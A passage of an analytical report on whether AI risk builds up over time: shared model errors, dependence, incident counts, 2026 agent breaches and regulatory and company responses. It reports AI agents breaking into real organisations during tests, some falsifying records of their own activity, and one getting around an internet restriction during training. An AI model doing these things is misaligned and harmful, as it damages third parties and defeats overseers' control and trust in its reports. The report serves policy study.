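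The same problem affects organisations that use AI to check AI. Kim and colleagues had models mark other models' answers. The markers gave less accurate models higher scores than they deserved, because they accepted wrong answers they would have given themselves. An AI auditor may therefore miss mistakes it shares with the system it audits.

In a simulated job market, Kim and colleagues had each of 20 employers use a randomly chosen model to rank applicants for the same job. Each employer interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.75^20, or about 0.3%. Some of that difference is appropriate, because applicants who don't suit the job should do badly with every employer. But applying elsewhere may not help much if an applicant is qualified and the models misjudge them.

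Shared mistakes also appear in software. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) studied changes to the 1,000 leading projects on GitHub and found nearly identical insecure code in unrelated projects. Kahn and Hastings found nine of their 17 types of flaw in code from all three chatbots. An attacker who learns to exploit one of these flaws may be able to attack many organisations with the same method.

It is less clear whether the danger is growing. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, which suggests that as models improve, they will agree more often when they are wrong. But more accurate models also make fewer mistakes, so shared mistakes could still become rarer. For example, if two models are both wrong on 20% of questions and agree on half of those, they give the same wrong answer to 10% of all questions. If better versions are both wrong on only 8% and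 agree on three quarters of those, the figure falls to 6%. However, more organisations may be relying on these models, which could increase the danger even if shared mistakes become rarer.

Shared errors between models are well established. The risk from them is plausibly building up because use is spreading, but nobody seems to have measured how the chance of deployed systems failing at the same time has changed from year to year. Organisations can reduce that chance by keeping a fallback that doesn't use a language model, such as trained staff or a simple fixed rule.

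### Dependence and what remains after withdrawal

The number of people and firms that use AI has grown quickly, but a firm can use AI heavily without depending on it. A firm depends on AI if it would struggle to stop using it. The most direct test would be to switch the system off for a week and see what happened to the work.

Hugging Face faced a similar test in July 2026 while it was investigating the attack by OpenAI's agents. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that staff first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers with leading commercial AI models. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the material looked like an attack. The staff then ran an open-weight model on their own computers and finished in hours what would usually have taken days.

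One investigation can't show a trend, and Hugging Face coped well. Its engineers could set up another model quickly, and presumably could have done the work more slowly without AI. A hospital or a town council in the same position might have had neither option. Hugging Face now advises other organisations to test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

Withdrawing a system may also leave damage behind. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, argues that organisations wrongly treat switching off an AI system as the end of its risks, and divides what can remain into six kinds:

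- public distrust of the institution
- harm for which nobody takes responsibility
- lost human skill
- false or biased classifications in the records
- working procedures that still assume the AI is there
- continuing harm to particular people

Frimpong's stronger example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. From 2013 to 2019, the tax authority used a machine-learning algorithm to flag possibly fraudulent benefit claims. It treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families, many of whom had to repay tens of thousands of euros. Some went bankrupt, and authorities took more than 1,600 children from their homes. By the time the government resigned in January 2021, the system was no longer in use. Later that year, fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation.

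The algorithm wasn't the only cause of the harm, since officials decided how to treat the people it flagged. Switching it off stopped the additions to the stock of harm, but the government still had to remove the existing stock case by case.

Amazon's experimental hiring tool is a much weaker example. The company developed it between 2014 and 2017 and dropped it after finding that it marked down women's applications. Frimpong suggests that recruiters may have kept judging applications in some of the ways the tool did, but acknowledges that there is no public evidence of this.

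Frimpong's paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how much debris exists. It proposes questions an auditor could answer, such as whether staff could still do the task competently without the system, and whether current records contain its old classifications. Organisations have little reason to ask them, because the answers could help people sue them. Frimpong therefore thinks regulators or large customers would have to require such an audit, with some legal protection for honest reporting.

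The Dutch case shows that harm can outlast the system that caused it. For such harm to accumulate, organisations would have to withdraw harmful systems faster than they repair the damage. That is plausible, but there is no count of either withdrawals or repairs. Growing dependence on AI is also plausible but unmeasured, and a steady rise in use is only indirect evidence of it.

### Incident counts

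Two public collections are meant to record what goes wrong with AI across all its uses. The AI Incident Database gathers reports of harm or near harm, mainly from news coverage and people who submit cases. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find incidents in the news. Both are useful for learning how AI systems fail, but a rising count in either would be weak evidence that risk is building up.

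Recorded incidents may rise only because more people use AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a database records 200 incidents in a year when 100 million people use AI, and 600 in a year when 500 million do. The count has tripled, but the rate has fallen from 2 incidents per million users to 1.2. Both the count and the rate matter, as they do for road deaths.

The number of recorded incidents may also have grown because more of them are reported. If journalists had become twice as likely to cover an AI failure, the later count of 600 would have been only 300 at the old rate of coverage, or 0.6 per million users. Mosk's data show how large this kind of effect can be. By June 2026 the Glasswing companies were disclosing more than four times as many flaws a month as in 2025, because they had a better way of finding them, but attackers exploited no more of those flaws than before. Known flaws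 are different from accidents, but the count of either grows when people look harder.

Calculating a real rate would require knowing how much people use every kind of AI in the databases. ChatGPT's user numbers are a poor substitute, because the databases also cover systems such as self-driving cars and facial recognition, and because an occasional user faces less risk than someone who lets an agent manage a bank account. The data on AI-written code come closest to a rate per use, and they show that the number of new problems per change rose much less than the number of changes.

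The counts can also be too low, because they miss harms that are hard to trace, such as the harm to the chatbot user Li and colleagues imagine. For harms like that, a flat count would be no better as evidence than a rising one. Incident counts alone don't support the claim that AI risk is accumulating.

### Agents that attacked real targets during tests

The breaches of 2026 are easier to verify than most entries in an incident database because the companies involved disclosed them. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its network and reached a limited set of internal data and several of the company's login credentials. Hugging Face did not yet know that the agents were OpenAI's. It found no sign that they had altered the public models and datasets on its site. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached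 three organisations during tests that staff had set up wrongly.

Most of the disclosed breaches happened while companies were training or testing their agents, so they are only indirect evidence of the risk from deployed AI. A company may test an agent with weaker safeguards than it would give customers, or set it a task that encourages hacking. Breaches could therefore be far more common in tests than in ordinary use. They could also be less common, because customers will eventually run many more agents than any test does and will watch most of them less closely.

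The incidents show that some agents can now break into well-defended companies, and customers may later use models with similar abilities. These new abilities aren't evidence that risk from earlier deployments has been building up.

An attack can even reduce the stock of risk. Hugging Face closed the weakness the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and improved its alarms. The company is probably harder to attack now than it was in June, although other organisations with similar weaknesses may have changed nothing.

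A few breaches in one year can't establish a trend either. Counting them by announcement date is particularly misleading. The tests that Anthropic described in July went back to April, so such a count would show a sudden cluster that partly reflects when companies chose to disclose. The evidence so far doesn't show that risk from deployed agents is building up. A better measure would be the number of unauthorised actions per million tasks that agents carry out for customers, which only the companies running the agents can count.

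## How fast institutions have responded to AI

Governments can order companies to count and report what their AI systems do. The European Union started writing such a law early, so the history of its AI Act shows how fast a large government moves over several years. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, about a year and a half before ChatGPT came out, with uses such as facial recognition in mind. Legislators added rules for general-purpose models while debating the bill.

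### The European timetable

| Step | Date | Years since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| The Act enters into force | August 2024 | 3.3 |
| First bans apply, for example on social scoring | February 2025 | 3.8 |
| Duties begin for providers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | 4.3 |
| The Commission can enforce those duties | August 2026 | 5.3 |
| New bans on AI that makes sexual images without consent or child abuse material | December 2026 | 5.6 |
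| High-risk duties begin for uses such as hiring and credit | December 2027, originally August 2026 | 6.6 |
| High-risk duties begin for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts | August 2028, originally August 2027 | 7.3 |

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to the law firm Cooley. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) sets out most of the later steps. The two dates for high-risk AI systems were still in place on 3 December 2026, according to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026).

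Companies selling general-purpose AI models in Europe had legal duties for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit using these powers had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A 60-member scientific panel that advises on frontier models had started only that June.

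By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been that year, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. In an open letter, three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged the EU to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, so the EU needs its own way to check those declarations.

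### What the postponement shows

The EU spent more than three years writing the high-risk duties, then postponed them in about eight months through a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission proposed the package in November 2025. The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of those duties would have applied.

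The European Commission said that countries had been slow to name the authorities and testing bodies that would apply the EU AI Act, and that the technical standards companies were supposed to follow did not exist. The Commission had contributed to the problem by twice missing its deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk, as Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* reports. Gabriele Mazzini, a lead author of the Act who left the Commission in 2024, told the New York Times that the aim had been to pass the law and think about implementation later. The Times report, carried by the Indian Express, also says that European leaders feared losing ground to the United States and China.

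This record is good evidence for Winter and Bullock's case for building capacity early. Most of the official reasons for the delay concern missing staff, standards or guidance, all of which governments could have begun to provide in 2022. But more staff would not have removed the worry about competitiveness, so a better-prepared EU might still have postponed something.

On Narayanan and Kapoor's view, the delay can look like sensible adaptation, because legislators stepped in before companies wasted money trying to comply with rules that nobody could yet explain to them. But legislators mainly changed the dates of the high-risk rules. That gives little evidence about whether they can repair a badly chosen category, which was the more serious worry about early rules.

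If risks build up over time, an exemption may matter more than the delay. According to Legal 500, a high-risk system already on the market before the new date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities are covered by a separate rule. A company could launch a hiring tool in November 2027, leave it largely unchanged, and avoid the high-risk duties for years. It would also have a reason not to improve the tool substantially, since doing so could make the duties apply. In the stock model, the delay allows 16 more months of additions, and the exemption then weakens the pressure to remove them. There is no estimate of how many systems this will affect.

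People who think control gets harder with delay can cite the same exemption as evidence. But the EU did not postpone its powers over general-purpose models, and those are the relevant ones for the risks that worry Amodei most, hacking and self-improvement.

The Omnibus also shows that the EU can move quickly. It added bans on AI-made intimate images and child abuse material, which applied about four months after it entered into force. On the first day of the bans, the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta about "nudification" apps on their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Victims of these apps can identify the harm, and hardly anyone defends it. Hiring tools are harder to regulate because applicants may never learn that the software misjudged them.

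### The United States and Britain

In April 2026 Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was too dangerous to release publicly. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, quickly drafted a bill that would require safety tests. Five months later the bill had not come to a vote. Some members wanted to wait until after the November elections, and others didn't want to regulate an industry that President Trump wanted to leave alone. The Democrats then won both houses of Congress, and surveys suggest that concern about AI and data centres was part of the reason. Their victory may open what Kingdon called a policy window, but the new Congress would still have to agree on a bill and get it past the president.

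Trump's administration has relied on voluntary arrangements. An executive order in June set up voluntary testing of frontier models. On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord came ten weeks after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, which is very fast for an agreement of this kind. No court can enforce it, which is probably one reason it came so quickly.

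Some US states have passed binding laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires developers to report certain dangerous incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). Neither law applies across a whole market the way the EU's powers do, but a large developer can't easily avoid doing business in both states.

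Britain has no law aimed at frontier models. Its government has hinted at an AI bill for some time but had not published a consultation by mid-September, according to Mondaq. That month a parliamentary committee described the existing rules as "patchy and confused" and asked for a new law, an independent oversight body and a legal footing for the AI Security Institute, which tests models for the government. The institute relies on companies to cooperate voluntarily. This system had worked quickly when companies took part, but the government had no power to make them do so. Anthropic did not give the institute Claude Mythos 5.1 to test before release, which Mondaq says was a first for a major model.

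### Would reporting duties have caught the incidents?

The incidents of 2026 are a good test of laws that were already in force. Companies in the EU must report "serious incidents" involving the most capable general-purpose models, and OpenAI did report the Hugging Face attack to the Commission. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that this was partly luck, because the Act's definition may not cover the attack at all. Its analysis, together with its separate recommendations for California, gives these results:

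| Rule | Did it cover the Hugging Face attack? |
|---|---|
| EU: the Act's own definition | Probably not. Nobody was hurt, Hugging Face isn't critical infrastructure, and "property" seems to mean physical objects. |
| EU: the Commission's guidelines | Probably. They add serious cybersecurity breaches, but they don't bind companies or courts. |
| California: loss of control | No. It must cause death or bodily injury. |
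| California: catastrophic harm | No. It takes 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. |
| California: a model deceives its developer | Unclear. The deception must materially increase catastrophic risk. |

California's last category is the closest fit, since some of the agents falsified records of their own activity. But the developer decides whether this raised the risk of a catastrophe, and one that would rather not report can reasonably decide that it didn't.

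OpenAI's legal duties also depend on which model did the damage. The AI Act applies mainly to models on the European market, but an internal model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the attack. LawAI thinks the Act covers the attack more naturally because GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released that model on 9 July, while the incident was under way. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a stronger argument for saying nothing. California's duty applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and it isn't publicly known whether the internal model passed that threshold.

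Two earlier incidents illustrate these gaps. In May, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the Commission. In June, an Australian government health portal was breached, and OpenAI hasn't said whether it reported that incident. An early report on RubyGems would have given officials about two months' warning before the Hugging Face incident, though they might have done little with it because the Commission's enforcement powers didn't begin until August.

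Even under a clearer duty to report, companies would not have reported some incidents at the time because they hadn't noticed them. Anthropic's agents had been breaking into other organisations since April, but the company found out only when it reviewed 141,000 test runs in July. LawAI therefore wants California to require companies to have reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, and to report near misses and observable events such as a model getting around its developer's controls.

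A report under SB 53 wouldn't necessarily have warned other developers exposed to the same failure either. The law lets California share reports with parts of the state and federal governments, but doesn't provide for sharing them with other developers. This is a serious weakness because the failure spread across the industry. Google's Gemini broke into three companies during tests in May, and Meta's Muse broke into another after a test gave it internet access by mistake, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model*. Google disclosed its incidents only in September, after a newspaper asked. That spring, AI companies had no system like the airlines' for reporting near misses confidentially.

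California has started to respond with an executive order that requires state agencies to recommend changes to SB 53, including a definition that covers incidents like the Hugging Face attack. If legislators adopt these changes, the state will have corrected a new law based on experience, but the correction will apply only to later incidents.

### The companies' own pauses

AI companies responded faster than any legislature. In August OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Anthropic stopped its outside hacking tests and paused some riskier kinds of training for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In late September OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers worried about unauthorised behaviour.

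OpenAI responded quickly in August, but its measures didn't solve the problem. On 20 September, about a month after OpenAI announced its first pause, one of its agents got around a restriction on internet access during training, and OpenAI paused again. The Press Trust of India reported this in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI may have caught the second agent sooner because it was watching more closely.

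On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic first wanted better alignment and protection against theft. The delay will last at least six weeks, and the company may extend it in January. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models.

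This is the best evidence so far that a leading company will slow down without a disaster of its own or a government order. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, although one day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence about whether caution hurts a company financially. The commitment is limited, because Anthropic chose the length of the delay and will decide when it ends, and outsiders can't easily tell when training would otherwise have begun. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which suggests that one company can't wait long on its own without falling behind.

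The companies might wait longer if they acted together, but an agreement between competitors to slow down could break competition law. Amodei has asked for a narrow exemption. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces that law, said in September that he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests because they could shut out smaller rivals. His suspicion is reasonable, but it delays an agreement even if the companies all want one.

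### An attack on a British ministry

On 26 November 2026 a cyberattack hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state pensions and most working-age benefits. The department took online services down as a precaution, but payments continued. Four days later the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told members of Parliament that the speed and nature of the attack indicated the use of AI tools. He then said the government was confirming it, but his office kept to the earlier, weaker wording, as Martin (2026) reports in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*.

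By 1 December the government had not said who was responsible, which agency had made the assessment, or whether AI had helped human attackers or carried out the attack itself. The department had found no evidence that anyone had taken personal data. This was probably an AI-assisted crime against a government, but investigators have not yet published enough to confirm it.

The National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cybersecurity agency, reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026), the agency said the attackers were using old weaknesses and doing nothing an ordinary criminal couldn't do, but their attacks were now faster, cheaper and more persistent. That fits the earlier point that risk can rise even if the number of flaws doesn't.

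Burnham ordered an investigation and a review of every department's defences within days. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI and said Britain would seek an international agreement during its G20 presidency in 2027. The AI Security Institute had warned him that AI systems could begin to develop their own AI tools, according to Daily Sabah's *Cyberattack on UK's pensions department 'enabled' by AI*. Repairs have been slower, and engineers may need years to replace the old systems the review finds. In January the government admitted that it could not meet its target of protecting all its organisations from known weaknesses by 2030, and it has repeatedly delayed a plan for the wider economy, most recently to 9 December.

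### The two speeds

The usual measure of how fast AI is improving is the length of task a model can complete, based on the time a skilled person would need. METR counts a model as able to complete tasks of a given length if it succeeds half the time. Recent estimates are that this length doubles about every four months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months, using a stricter 80% success rate, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives "roughly every four months".

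The AI Act took 24 months to get from entry into force to enforcement powers over general-purpose models. At one doubling every four months, that is six doublings, or a factor of 2^6 = 64. A model that could do ten-minute tasks at the start would have a successor that could do tasks of nearly 11 hours by the end. The other responses compare like this:

| Response | Time | Growth in task length over that time |
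|---|---|---|
| AI Act, from entry into force to powers over general-purpose models | 24 months | 64 times |
| Postponement of the first high-risk duties | 16 months | 16 times |
| Trahan and Obernolte's bill, from drafting to September without a vote | 5 months | 2.4 times |
| New EU bans, from entry into force to application | about 4 months | about 2 times |
| White House accord, from OpenAI's disclosure to signing | 10 weeks | 1.5 times |
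| Anthropic's delay to pretraining | 6 weeks | 1.3 times |

The factor of 64 is uncertain because a small change in the doubling time makes a large difference over two years. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time at 89 days since 2024 but 196 days since 2019. Over 24 months, the first gives a factor of nearly 300 and the second about 13. METR also says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so nobody knows the newest models' time horizons exactly.

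AI progress may still be speeding up. METR's researchers believe help from AI explains much of the doubling in Anthropic's pace of development over the past year.

Task length measures capability, not harm. A model that can do tasks 64 times as long doesn't cause 64 times as much damage, and most of its extra ability may go into ordinary work. Laws don't have to change every time task length doubles. A duty to report an autonomous cyberattack makes as much sense for a model that works for a week as for one that works for an hour, but a duty that depends on a computing threshold or a list of known uses goes out of date much sooner. Legislators who expect to be slow therefore have good reason to write rules about observable events and let officials update the details.

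### Learning or falling behind

Institutions have responded better to AI than to most of the earlier technologies. Congress took 28 years to regulate boilers effectively, and governments took 13 years to limit ozone-depleting chemicals. The EU went from a first proposal to enforcement powers over general-purpose models in just over five years, even though those models were barely in public use at the time of the proposal. By the end of 2026, the EU was using what it had learned from incidents to question companies, California was reconsidering its definitions, and two leading developers had delayed their own work. Nobody had died in the attacks that prompted most of these actions, so on this reading institutions acted on early warnings.

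These responses look weaker when judged by what they can compel anyone to do. Most of the fast ones are voluntary, and the companies can end them when they like. Europe's binding duties for high-risk uses are now further away than they were a year ago. The New York Times interviewed more than 20 lawmakers, technologists and policy experts, who said the gap between policy and technology is among the widest ever. That is opinion, not measurement, but the British MP Darren Jones gave a plausible reason for the gap when he said that governments think in "time scales of years, not weeks or months".

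The record supports the first reading on how fast institutions notice problems and the second on how fast they take binding action. Institutions now respond to public incidents within weeks, but enforceable rules still take years, partly because it takes time to find people able to enforce them. The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic will test whether a quick response can lead to binding action. If the answers are poor, the Commission can examine the models itself, using a legal power it has had since August and a safety unit of about 40 people.
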